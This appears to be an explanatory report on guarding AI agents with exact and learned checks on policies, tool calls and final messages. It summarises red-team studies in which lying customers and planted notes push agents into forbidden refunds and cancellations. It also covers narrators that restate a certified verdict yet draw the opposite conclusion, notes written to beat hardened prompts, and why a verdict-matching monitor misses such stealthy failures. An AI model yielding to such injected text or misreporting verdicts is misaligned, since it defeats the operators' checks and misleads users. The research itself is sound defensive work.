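A solver can find some gaps before any user does. In August 2026 Google released a tool that looks for them in policies written in Common Expression Language, a small language for writing conditions such as who may put software into production. The tool translates the policy for Z3, a widely used SMT solver.

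Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) includes an example about ports, the numbers that identify services on a networked computer. An engineer assumes that every request will use either a low port or a high one, and writes:

*port* > 1024 or *port* ≤ 80

To test whether this statement covers every request, the solver looks for a port that makes it false. Every port from 81 to 1024 does, and the tool returns 81 as its counterexample. The gap contains 944 ports, including 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. If the policy has one rule for low ports and one for high ports, a request to port 443 matches neither, and the policy's default applies.

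Port numbers run from 0 to 65,535, so the gap makes up about 1.4 percent of them. A hundred tests on randomly chosen ports would miss it about 23 percent of the time. The solver finds it because it works on the inequalities instead of testing individual ports.

The airline's two rules have the same kind of gap. Rule 1 grants a refund if the airline cancelled and the passenger hasn't flown any part of the journey, and Rule 2 refuses a refund if the passenger has flown any part of it. A designer can find cases that the rules leave undecided by giving the solver two copies of the rules, with the same facts but separate outcomes, and checking whether one copy can grant a refund while the other refuses it.

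| *cancelled* | *flownPart* | Outcomes the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | refund |
| yes | yes | no refund |
| no | yes | no refund |
| no | no | either |

The solver returns the last row. Neither rule covers a passenger who changes their mind about a flight that is going ahead. The airline may want to refuse these refunds or make them depend on the type of ticket, but someone has to decide. Until then, a lenient gate will let such claims through. A person could find this gap by reading the table because it covers only two facts. Nobody could write out a table for hundreds of variables, but the designer could still run the same query on the solver, which might run out of time.

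Designers can also write a requirement and ask the solver for a case that violates it. In another of Google's examples, a company wants to refuse any unapproved software that doesn't come from an administrator. The first condition in its policy admits privileged software to production without checking either approval or source, and the tool returns a request that gets through. The same method would have exposed the conflict in the Ryanair rules. If a designer had asked whether a passenger can miss an operating flight because the airline denied them boarding, the solver would have found no such case.

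This only works for requirements that somebody thinks to write down. AWS's generated scenarios avoid that problem because the solver produces a combination of values that the rules permit, and an expert decides whether it should be possible. ARc shows the most suspicious combinations first. In the parental-leave example, the expert might see a full-time employee with three months of service who is eligible for leave. If the expert rejects the scenario and explains why, ARc proposes a change to the rules.

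ARc's linter, which automatically checks for contradictory rules, unused variables, and groups of rules unconnected to the rest, takes less work but is less thorough. An unused variable can be a sign of a missing rule. If the policy model has a variable for vouchers that no rule uses, the translation has probably lost the document's rules about vouchers.

None of these searches can find a missing variable, because they all work with the variables that already exist. A scenario with a cancelled flight, no travel and a refund looks correct to an expert who doesn't think of vouchers. Google's tool also reports "inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a custom function it can't model, and the developer must again choose whether to fail open or closed.

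People mostly have to find missing variables themselves. For each combination of values that the rules settle, a reviewer can ask whether two customers who both fit it could deserve different answers. Real conversations also help, since ambiguous or missing translations in the Ryanair study usually meant that the policy needed new or better variables. Honest users will reveal many of these gaps by mentioning facts that the model can't record, but attackers have no reason to mention those facts.

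### What human review adds

In the Ryanair study, An and colleagues also measured how much review improves a policy model by comparing the one ARc had generated with a version that people had spent several hours revising. The 62 tests were a mix of statements taken directly from the policy and questions and answers from a language model and three people.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
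| Wrongly approved, out of 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Correctly approved, out of 44 | 11 | 20 |
| Soundness rate | 96.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 25% | 45.5% |

Recall rose substantially, although ARc still withheld approval from more than half of the correct answers. The perfect soundness rate is much weaker evidence because the improvement came from just two answers. A checker that makes no false approvals in 18 independent tests could still have an underlying false-approval rate of about 15 percent. Some of the tests had also been used in the revision process. About a third were new, and if those had the same mix as the rest, only six of them could have revealed a false approval. Nobody tried to exploit the revised policy.

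Some of the problems were in Ryanair's document, not in the translation. The document offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight qualifies. It is also unclear what happens if someone dies on the day of travel rather than before it. The airline has to settle these questions because the text doesn't answer them.

For the same reason, ARc's fidelity report can't replace this kind of review. According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyFidelityReport*, the report links parts of the policy to the statements they came from. A reviewer can use those links to look for sentences that no rule covers. But if the document omits a case, a policy model that also omits it still matches the document and could get a perfect score.

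### Changing the policy until the tests pass

In June 2026, AWS introduced a refinement tool that changes a policy until it passes the customer's tests. The tool will repair the failures those tests reveal, but whether it also repairs the underlying gap depends on how closely the tests specify the rule.

Suppose the parental-leave policy has two tests for full-time employees. An employee with 24 months of service should be eligible, and one with 3 months should not. A rule that sets the minimum at any whole number of months from 4 to 24 passes both tests, but of these 21 rules, only the 12-month minimum is correct. Tests at 11 and 12 months would rule out the other 20, but the person writing the tests has to know that the boundary matters.

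An automatic repair could also change the wrong part of the system. If the translator records "2 years" as 2 months, a test about an employee with two years of service will fail even though the rules are correct. Lowering the minimum to two months would make the test pass, but it would also grant leave to employees with only two months of service. AWS tells developers who debug a failed test by hand to check the translation before the rules, and an automatic tool would need to do the same.

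Google similarly warns that an agent that overfits a policy to its tests "may fail spectacularly in production". AWS's announcement includes no results on tests the tool hadn't already used, so it is unclear how often this happens. A customer can find out by withholding some tests from the tool.

A solver can also help by comparing the policy before and after the change. In Google's example, an agent rewrites a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production but drops a pair of brackets, so the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. Tests that covered only production systems would still pass, but the solver finds a request outside production that the two versions treat differently. A customer who reviews such differences before accepting a refinement is much less likely to miss an unwanted change, although the comparison can't reveal gaps that both versions share.

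### Must some prompt always get through?

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no amount of this work can make a system secure. When NIST announced his proof in June 2026, he said it showed that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The claim explicitly includes systems that combine language models with symbolic rules.

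Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, mechanically checkable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The proof runs as follows:

1. A policy that forbids some prompt forbids infinitely many, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt makes a longer forbidden prompt.
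2. Choose a large number *n*, and for each forbidden prompt *x* consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some *x*. Then one could write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof.
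4. This program is short. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For large *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs *x*. That makes the statement about *x* false, although the checker verified a proof of it. So no such proof can exist.

Chaitin's argument is sound, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to output *x*, and a guardrail can block *x* without that information.

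A guardrail that blocks every prompt longer than ten characters forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, and there are true statements about program length that no checker can prove for them. The guardrail still blocks them all by counting characters. It would be useless in practice, but it shows that the unprovable statements don't let an attacker get past the guardrail. The program in step 3 can only work if there is a mechanical way to list the forbidden prompts.

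A second theorem in the article covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. Vassilev points out that there are too many possible prompts for any organization to ever test them all, which is a serious practical obstacle but not a logical one.

Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing than his theorem. People can express a harmful request in endless ways, for example by wrapping it in fiction or building up to it over several messages, and a guardrail has to detect the harmful intent each time. Even without the theorem, it makes sense to follow his advice to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails to stop them, and limit the damage when one succeeds, so that attacks are not worth making.

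Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a limit on checking whether programs comply with rules. In his setting, an AI agent writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one to decide whether it may run. He considers three rules separately: the program must never perform a forbidden action, must never let its output depend on a secret, and must always answer eventually. Under the first rule, the gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the program in isolation until it performs the action. But a program that first carries out some other computation and then performs the forbidden action is safe exactly when that computation never ends, and no procedure can confirm this for every computation that never ends. So no system of checkable certificates can cover all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. Under the other two rules, no procedure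 can reliably confirm every violation either.

Despite this result, a gatekeeper can avoid approving any dangerous program by accepting only programs with a verified certificate of safety, though it will also reject some safe ones. If a rule applies only to a program's first *T* steps, the gatekeeper can decide every case, but for some programs this takes nearly as long as running all *T* steps. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the hard cases were rare unless someone constructed them on purpose.

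A refund form is far simpler than a program. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible sets of answers, and a solver can check that the rules settle each one. A solver can sometimes handle an unlimited number of inputs too. It could check the port rule for every whole number at once, because a formula defines exactly which ports the rule covers. Nobody has a formula that defines which English messages describe a passenger who has already flown, so a solver can't check whether a translator handles them all. A company can prove that its rules give an answer for every combination of its variables, but it can't prove in the same way that the translator will choose the right combination for every message, or that the variables include every fact that matters.

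## Do checks on actions stop users who lie or apply pressure?

An airline's chatbot can misunderstand a message in many ways, but it can pay a refund only through a tool call, so the airline can put its checker there. When the chatbot requests a refund, the checker tests the request against the rules and the airline's own records just before the call runs, without translating the conversation. The passenger's wording can then affect the result only through facts that the records don't contain.

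### One refund request

Suppose a passenger flew the outbound leg last week, and the airline has since cancelled the return flight. The passenger writes that they never travelled at all. The agent accepts this and requests a refund, with a reservation number and an amount as the arguments. The software that runs the tools holds the request back and goes through four steps:

1. It checks the types of the arguments. The reservation number must have the right format and the amount must be a number, so the request has no field for a claim such as "I haven't flown".
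2. It takes the passenger's identity from their login and checks that the reservation is theirs.
3. It looks up the reservation and sets *cancelled* and *flownPart* from the airline's records. Both are true.
4. It applies the rules. Rule 2 forbids a refund to anyone who has flown part of the journey, so the software refuses the call and returns the reason to the agent.

The passenger can't change the result of step 3 by rewording the story, because the check doesn't rely on a model's translation of the message. The check therefore avoids symbol drift, added premises and silent corrections, which all arise in that translation. The rules and the records can still contain mistakes.

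Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, built a checker of this kind with rules written in Lean. It lets a call run only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation produces no errors. If a record is missing, the checker refuses the call. Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. They proved that the checker's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules for every possible history of events. This guarantee assumes that the records are accurate and that every call with real consequences passes through the checker.

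Meta's AI support assistant didn't check that users owned the accounts they asked to change, and attackers used it to take over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that attackers asked the assistant to change the email address on someone else's account, then requested a password reset. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* explains that the assistant sent a confirmation code to the new address. The code therefore proved only that the attacker could read email sent there. A code sent to the old address would have been a much better test of ownership, but the function the assistant called didn't require one.

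### Pressure on agents without a check

Many agents have the policy only in their instructions, so the same model must both help the customer and enforce the rules. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, tested how well such agents resist dishonest customers. In their system, CRAFT, four language models play the customer. One picks out the relevant parts of the policy, another plans a false story, a third lists true facts to withhold, and a fourth holds the conversation. To cancel a non-cancellable ticket, this customer might claim that they bought insurance or that the airline cancelled the flight, and avoid mentioning the cheap fare.

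The researchers tried 20 forbidden airline requests four times each. Against an agent running GPT-4o, 70 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with 42.5 percent when the simulated customer had no strategy. Seventeen of the 20 requests succeeded at least once. Most of the gain evidently came from lying, since the success rate fell to 46.6 percent without the model that planned the false story, but only to 67.5 percent without the list of facts to hide. Repeating the relevant rules to the agent before every reply helped against single attempts, but attackers given four attempts still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on average across five agent models.

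An airline knows whether it cancelled a flight and whether a passenger bought insurance through it, so a lookup would expose both lies in the example.

Models newer than GPT-4o also give in to pressure. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as agents for an online shop. The attacker, GPT-5.6 Sol, sees neither the policy nor the tools. When the agent refuses, it changes tactics, for example by claiming that the request is urgent or that another employee has already approved it. The failure rate averaged 39 percent, ranging from 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48 percent for Mistral Large 3. These figures overstate the attacker's success because an episode also counts as a failure if the agent avoids the forbidden action but doesn't complete the permitted alternative that the customer eventually requests.

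In another version, the customer first made an honest, unrelated request, such as naming someone to collect an order, and the average failure rate rose to 56 percent. Repeating the whole policy to two of the models just before the attack didn't lower their combined failure rate. A rule that depends only on the shop's records would give the same result however friendly the conversation had been.

### How many rules a program can enforce

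In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how many of an agent's rules can be covered by exact checks, which they call symbolic guardrails. They first reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks. In 61 percent, the agent receives no safety requirements, and another 24 percent state only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. These 85 percent therefore state no requirement precise enough to write an exact check for.

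The researchers then analyzed 126 requirements for three agents: an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. A program could enforce 93 of them (74 percent). For 88 of those 93, a simple check was enough, such as comparing the ticket's owner with the customer, or having a program rather than the model request confirmation. A simple check could also enforce the rule against cancelling a partly flown trip, but the standard airline benchmark leaves that rule to the model. The other five enforceable requirements needed more complex methods that track the order of events or the flow of information.

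The 74 percent figure depends heavily on where the rules came from. The airline and car benchmarks came with written policies, and a program could enforce 59 of their 69 requirements, or 86 percent. The medical benchmark had no policy, so language models wrote one, and a program could enforce only 60 percent of its requirements.

Finally, the researchers ran the agents with and without guardrails:

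| Agent | Runs with a violation, unguarded | Tasks completed, unguarded | Tasks completed, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

The guarded agents committed none of these violations because the guardrails refuse exactly the calls that the study counts as violations. The effect on ordinary tasks is more informative, since guardrails could also have blocked legitimate work. The completion rate rose in every comparison in the table. The gains for the car and the medical records were statistically significant, while those for the airline could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped the agents. An agent that receives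 the reason for a failed call can try a permitted action instead of finishing with the wrong one.

The highest violation rate in the study, 78 percent, occurred when manipulative users interacted with a medical agent that could write its own database requests. Replacing that general access with eight dedicated tools lowered the rate to 62 percent before the researchers added any guardrail.

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Across 1,390 conversations, five small Qwen models without a guard made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a record. With LeanGuard, no forbidden call ran. When refusals included the broken rule and a hint, the share of completed tasks fell from 72.7 to 70.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When refusals included neither, the share fell to 68.9 percent, which was a statistically significant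 drop.

LeanGuard was also tested against prompt injection attacks from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026). In one case from that collection, a user asked a GPT-5.2 agent to summarize a forum thread, and planted instructions led the agent to also refund a non-refundable gift-card order. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of attacks in the user's own messages from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, and of attacks through other content from 22.3 to 3.8 percent.

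Much of that protection came from a setting that let the agents read records but not change them, which cut the completion of legitimate tasks from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely needed changes, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent with no loss in legitimate tasks completed. Forbidding changes therefore does little harm where few people need them, but these results don't show how well the rules would separate legitimate refunds from forbidden ones under attack. LeanGuard also doesn't check the agent's replies, and attacks that did harm through the reply still succeeded in 30.2 percent of guarded customer-service and travel episodes.

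### Rules that depend on meaning

Hong and colleagues could not enforce 33 of the requirements in their study, 26 percent of the total. These mostly depend on what free text means. Some concern the agent's tone, some forbid it to make up information, and some prescribe the order in which it should ask for details. The rest, such as a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, require common sense. A program can't reliably decide whether "You ruined my holiday, so what are you going to do about it?" counts as asking.

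A company can sometimes replace such a rule with one that a program can apply. Hong and colleagues give the example of blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This would be easy to enforce, but any customer who knows the rule could get past it by typing the word. Customers who deserve compensation but don't know the rule may never receive it.

### Facts that only the passenger knows

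A typed argument can look like an established fact even if its value came straight from the conversation. In the airline benchmark, for example, a customer may cancel a restricted ticket if their insurance covers the reason. The airline can look up the insurance, but only the passenger knows whether they are ill or have changed their mind. A discount for people travelling to a funeral would raise the same problem. The sources of the facts determine what a dishonest passenger can achieve:

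| What the rule needs | Where the value comes from | What a lie can change |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the passenger has flown | The airline's records | Nothing |
| Whether they have insurance | The airline's records | Nothing |
| Which booking they mean | The conversation | The booking that the check looks up |
| Who they are | Their login or the conversation | Nothing with a login, possibly everything without one |
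| Why they are cancelling | The conversation | The reason, and so perhaps the verdict |

The fourth row matters for one of Hong and colleagues' own guardrails, which adds a customer number to the cancellation call and compares it with the owner of the ticket. The model supplies this number. If it copies whatever the user typed, the check shows only that the number matches the ticket, so someone with another passenger's details could pass. Taking the number from the login prevents this.

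A customer's consent can also come from the conversation. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact action and accepts it only once, so agreeing to one exchange can't authorize another. Its proof doesn't cover the step that records consent from the conversation. In the experiments, a language model did this and sometimes made mistakes. Having the customer press a button to confirm would be more reliable.

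### Guards that read the conversation

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, argue that a guard needs to read the conversation. They classified 43 requirements in the airline policy and found that 29 can't be checked from the arguments of a call alone. By their labels, ten of the 29 need only a database lookup, which an exact check can do, so the figure overstates the case against exact checks. The other 19, or 44 percent of the requirements, involve the conversation, such as the requirement that the agent ask whether the customer wants travel insurance.

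They also prove that a guard without access to the conversation history must make mistakes, for the same reason that a policy with a missing variable does. If an agent makes the same booking call after two conversations, and the customer confirmed the booking in only one, the guard must treat both calls alike.

To measure the loss, let *A* be the call, *H* the history, and *p*(*H*, *A*) the probability that the call complies with the policy. The guard gives each call a score from 0 to 1, and its penalty is the squared difference between the score and the truth (1 if the call complies, 0 if not). Ignoring the history then adds at least this amount to the average penalty:

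E[Var(*p*(*H*, *A*) | *A*)]

The added penalty from not seeing the history is the variance of *p* among histories that lead to the same call, averaged over all calls. If customers confirmed half of the bookings and only the history shows which half, the best score to give each booking without the history is 0.5. The error is then 0.5 every time, and the added penalty is its square, 0.25.

Reading the conversation removes this penalty because it shows whether a passenger gave a reason. It doesn't show whether the reason is true, so lies remain a problem.

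PolicyGuard is a second language model that reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool in question. It passes or blocks each call that would change a record, and explains each block to the agent. With it, the share of airline tasks that agents got right in all four attempts rose from 46 to 58 percent with GPT-5.4, from 72 to 78 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48 to 60 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers removed the conversation from the input of a version without the checklist, GPT-5.4's success on tasks that required changing a record fell from 26 percent to zero.

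They then tried three attacks on the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse, again with GPT-5.4. The table gives the number of tasks on which it behaved correctly in all four attempts:

| Attack | Agent alone | With PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 24 |
| The customer claims that a supervisor approved the request | 18 | 21 |
| The customer claims to have completed the required steps earlier | 17 | 23 |
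| A planted note in the search results claims prior approval | 16 | 22 |

PolicyGuard helped in every case, but each attack reduced its score. The attacks used fixed wording, so the test provides little evidence of how PolicyGuard would perform against an adaptive attacker. PolicyGuard's prompt includes an instruction to trust only values that tool results confirm, and Kang and colleagues credit that instruction with much of the resistance to false claims. Reading *flownPart* from the airline's records applies the same principle, but PolicyGuard depends on a language model to follow the instruction.

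In two cases the researchers examined, PolicyGuard relied on false claims by the agent. It allowed a payment because the agent claimed a gift card had enough money on it, and a booking because the agent claimed the flight existed. The airline's system rejected both calls. PolicyGuard also blocked a customer's clear confirmation because it wasn't the single word "yes". A language model had generated its checklist, which left out the rule against changing cabin after the passenger has flown part of the trip. The full policy was still in the prompt, but a database lookup would have enforced that rule without depending on the model to apply it.

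### Training a guard on violations

A company can also train a guard, as Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) did at AWS with a 14-billion-parameter model in *AgentPolicyForge*. A language model writes requests designed to produce compliant or forbidden calls, and an agent that hasn't seen the policy turns them into tool calls. The calls run in a test environment, where a rule-checking program confirms which ones break the policy. The guard then trains on equal numbers of compliant and forbidden calls. Attack strategies that prove useful in training go into an archive for the next round.

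After ten rounds, the researchers compared the guard with Claude Sonnet 5 working alone with the policy in its instructions:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy | Trained guard |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, familiar groups of scenarios | 14.8% | 8.2% |
| Successful attacks, new groups of scenarios | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Legitimate requests rejected, familiar groups | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Legitimate requests rejected, new groups | 9.2% | 5.9% |

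The guard reduced successful attacks by a relative 44 percent in the familiar groups and 40 percent in the new ones. Some of this reduction came from the guard being stricter. Before training, the same model with the same prompt rejected only 3.6 percent of legitimate requests in the familiar groups, but it let through far more attacks.

About one attack in twelve still succeeded against the trained guard, and the attacks weren't tailored to it. Exact checks might have done better on this test, because the researchers kept only cases on which their rule-checking program reached a definite judgment, but they didn't compare the guard with a complete set of such checks. They trained a guard because a company may have a written policy but no code to enforce it, and a learned guard can work directly from the text.

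### Combining exact checks and learned guards

Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested both types of guard against their manipulative customers. The exact guard used a call's arguments, the shop's records and earlier tool results, and the learned guard was a version of PolicyGuard. The average failure rate fell from 39.3 percent to 30.9 percent with the exact guard and 29.9 percent with the learned one. The researchers also scored agents on whether they refused attacks while still completing similar legitimate requests. The exact guard raised this score by 8.6 percentage points, and the learned guard raised it by only 2.0.

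The exact guard can miss a violation that shows only in the conversation, and it can't make an agent complete the permitted alternative. Its remaining failures therefore don't mean that pressure weakened its checks.

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, an exact guard with code generated by a language model did much worse. It blocked so many legitimate changes that Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 72 to 58 percent. Hong and colleagues implemented and tested their own checks and found no loss of task success. The harm to ordinary customers therefore probably depends more on the quality of the code than on the use of exact rules.

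The two types of guard can work together if a call runs only when both accept it, so that the learned guard can't overturn a refusal by the exact check. An attacker who completely fools the learned guard still can't make a call that breaks a rule the exact check covers, provided the rule is coded correctly and the records it uses are accurate. The learned guard adds some protection for rules that depend on the conversation, such as one that requires the customer's real agreement to a change.

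However, a legitimate request now fails if either guard wrongly blocks it. The designer can limit this by using the learned guard only for rules that have no exact check and sending its refusals to a person. Hong and colleagues similarly recommend exact checks wherever possible and learned guards for the other important requirements. None of these studies measured how well the combination resists attack.

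Neither guard can catch a passenger who invents an illness and tells a consistent story. The airline can ask for a medical certificate and verify it with the doctor, or offer a fare that passengers can cancel for any reason by paying a fee. If it prefers to take passengers at their word, it can at least cap the amount of these refunds.

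## Can the final message contradict a correct verdict?

An exact check on the refund call protects the airline's money, but if a language model writes the message to the passenger, it may still promise a refund that the checker rejected. Huang and Deng studied this last step, narration, in June 2026. They assumed that the translation was faithful and the verdicts were correct, so every wrong answer they counted came from the model that reported the verdict.

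### Two ways to misreport a verdict

In their experiments the question is whether a system always has some property. Someone might ask, for example, whether a lift can be relied on never to move with its doors open. The answer takes four steps:

1. The question becomes a formula that describes a violation of the property.
2. A solver decides whether the formula is satisfiable, in the ordinary logical sense. If it is, a violation is possible and the property does not hold. If it isn't, the property holds.
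3. A separate program checks the evidence for the solver's answer, which turns it into a certified verdict.
4. A language model receives the question, the formula, the certified verdict and any notes attached to it. It writes an explanation that ends with two lines, one restating the verdict and one giving the conclusion.

Huang and Deng illustrate the danger with a formula of three clauses, in which ∨ means "or":

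(x ∨ y) ∧ ¬x ∧ ¬y

The last two clauses make *x* and *y* false, while the first needs at least one of them to be true, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose it describes a violation, and a planted note falsely claims that the verdict is out of date. The model can then respond in three ways:

| Response | Restated verdict | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | unsatisfiable | the property holds |
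| Compliant failure | satisfiable | the property does not hold |
| Stealthy failure | unsatisfiable | the property does not hold |

In a compliant failure, the model follows the planted text throughout, whereas in a stealthy failure it repeats the verdict correctly and then draws the opposite conclusion. A specialist would notice the contradiction, but many readers don't know that "unsatisfiable" is a favorable result here.

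### What planted text did to five small models

Huang and Deng tested five open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. The formulas had only eight or ten variables, so a program could confirm every verdict independently of the solver. For a satisfiable formula, it checked that the solver's values satisfied every clause, and for an unsatisfiable one, it tried all 256 or 1,024 combinations.

The planted text sat either in a comment inside the formula or in a note beside the verdict. Blatant versions told the model what to report. Subtle ones presented the false conclusion as a correction or as something colleagues had already confirmed. Each model faced each of the four attacks on 24 formulas, for a total of 480 trials. The researchers then repeated the trials with a hardened prompt. It told the model that the formula and notes were untrusted and could not override the verified verdict, and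 instructed it to ignore any instructions in them.

| Attack | Wrong conclusion | Wrong conclusion, stealthy | Wrong conclusion, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant, in the formula | 70% | 57% | 7% |
| Subtle, in the formula | 47% | 18% | 14% |
| Blatant, in a note | 57% | 27% | 17% |
| Subtle, in a note | 71% | 39% | 18% |
| All four | 61% | 35% | 14% |

Without planted text or pressure, the only errors in 240 reports were four by Llama, so the task was easy. On average, neither the location nor the tone of the attack mattered much, but blatant text worked better inside the formula and subtle text worked better in a note.

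The choice of model mattered much more. The next table also includes a separate test in which the user claimed to have solved the problem by hand and reached the opposite answer.

| Model | Contradicted the verdict under user pressure | Wrong conclusion, planted text | Wrong conclusion, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0% | 91% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17% | 81% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 54% | 24% |
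| DeepSeek-R1 8B | no result | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23% | 28% | 1% |

DeepSeek-R1 has no result for user pressure because it kept trying to solve the formula itself and ran out of time. gpt-oss-20B never gave way to an insistent user, but it adopted the conclusion planted in a note beside the result nine times out of ten. Perhaps it treated the note as part of the official record and the user's objection as an opinion. Testing it only with insistent users would have made it seem very reliable.

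The figures for individual combinations of model and attack are rough. Qwen had no failures in 24 trials with a blatant note, but its true failure rate could still be about 12 percent.

### Attacks written against the hardened prompt

The hardened prompt cut wrong conclusions from 61 to 14 percent, a large gain for a paragraph of text. Huang and Deng then wrote two notes aimed at the prompt. In the first, they wrote that the warning about untrusted text didn't apply to the note. It succeeded 64 percent of the time without the hardened prompt and 43 percent with it. They wrote the second as if it came from the author of the system's instructions and dismissed the warning as a mistake. The hardened prompt cut its success rate from 75 to 22 percent.

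Both attacks were notes, so the fairest comparison is with the ordinary notes, which succeeded 17 and 18 percent of the time against the same prompt. Impersonation gained little over these, but claiming an exemption more than doubled the success rate. The researchers wrote both notes in advance, and an attacker who could revise a note after each failure might do better.

Hardening appears to have reduced stealthy and compliant failures by similar proportions. Wrong conclusions fell from 295 to 68, and the stealthy share went from 57 to 53 percent. Stealthy failures therefore fell from about 168 to 36 and compliant ones from about 127 to 32, reductions of about 79 and 75 percent. Huang and Deng infer that hardening mainly removes compliant failures and barely helps with stealthy ones, but the similar share means only that the remaining failures were about as hard to detect as before.

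### Would a newer model do better?

Huang and Deng left out frontier models, partly because closed systems are harder to inspect and their answers vary from run to run. More capable models have been tested on related tasks, such as summarizing email, filling in records or calling tools. The results suggest that these models resist open commands far better than the five small models do, but resist false information only somewhat better.

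In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn industrial documents, such as safety data sheets, into structured records. Injected text succeeded in 65 percent of 3,000 trials. Against a Claude Sonnet model, commands to override the instructions never worked, but false corrections of the facts worked 45 percent of the time. The 45 percent figure may be too high, because the researchers counted successes by searching the output for telltale text, and Claude sometimes quoted a planted value while reporting that it had ignored it.

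*LongPIBench* (2026) found a similar split when two older OpenAI models summarized emails. Injections that claimed authority succeeded 69 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 68 percent against GPT-4.1, while plainer ones never succeeded more than 3 percent of the time. Developers have presumably trained these models to distrust text that gives orders, but a false correction is harder to recognize because real documents also contain corrections. Tests of a newer model as a narrator should therefore include notes that claim the verdict is mistaken, as well as notes that tell the model what to write.

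*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 frontier models in 41 scenarios. The competition came closer to testing stealthy failure, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a successful attack made the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

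Later models have improved further. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20 percent against GPT 5.6 Sol. But attackers are improving too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that shared notes while they searched for injections that work. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted the attacks in about two-thirds of the scenarios, while three leading open-weight models resisted them in almost none.

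Those two results concern hijacked actions, and changing one word in a message could be easier or harder than hijacking an action. Against Huang and Deng's fixed texts, a frontier narrator would probably fail much less than 61 percent of the time, but this evidence gives no reason to think it would always withstand a patient attacker.

An operator also can't count on the model to report an attack. In *Prompting Science Report 5*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in papers that models had to grade. The models that resisted the instructions almost never mentioned them.

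### Why a monitor needs to know the answer

Since the certified verdict is available, the obvious safeguard is a monitor, a small program that compares it with the verdict restated in the message and blocks the message if they differ. This catches every compliant failure. It can't catch a stealthy one, for a simple reason:

1. The monitor receives two things, the certified verdict and the restated verdict.
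2. For an unsatisfiable formula, a faithful message restates the verdict as "unsatisfiable", so the two match.
3. A stealthy failure also restates it as "unsatisfiable", by definition.
4. The monitor has the same input in both cases and must make the same decision. If it passes the faithful message, it passes the stealthy failure too.

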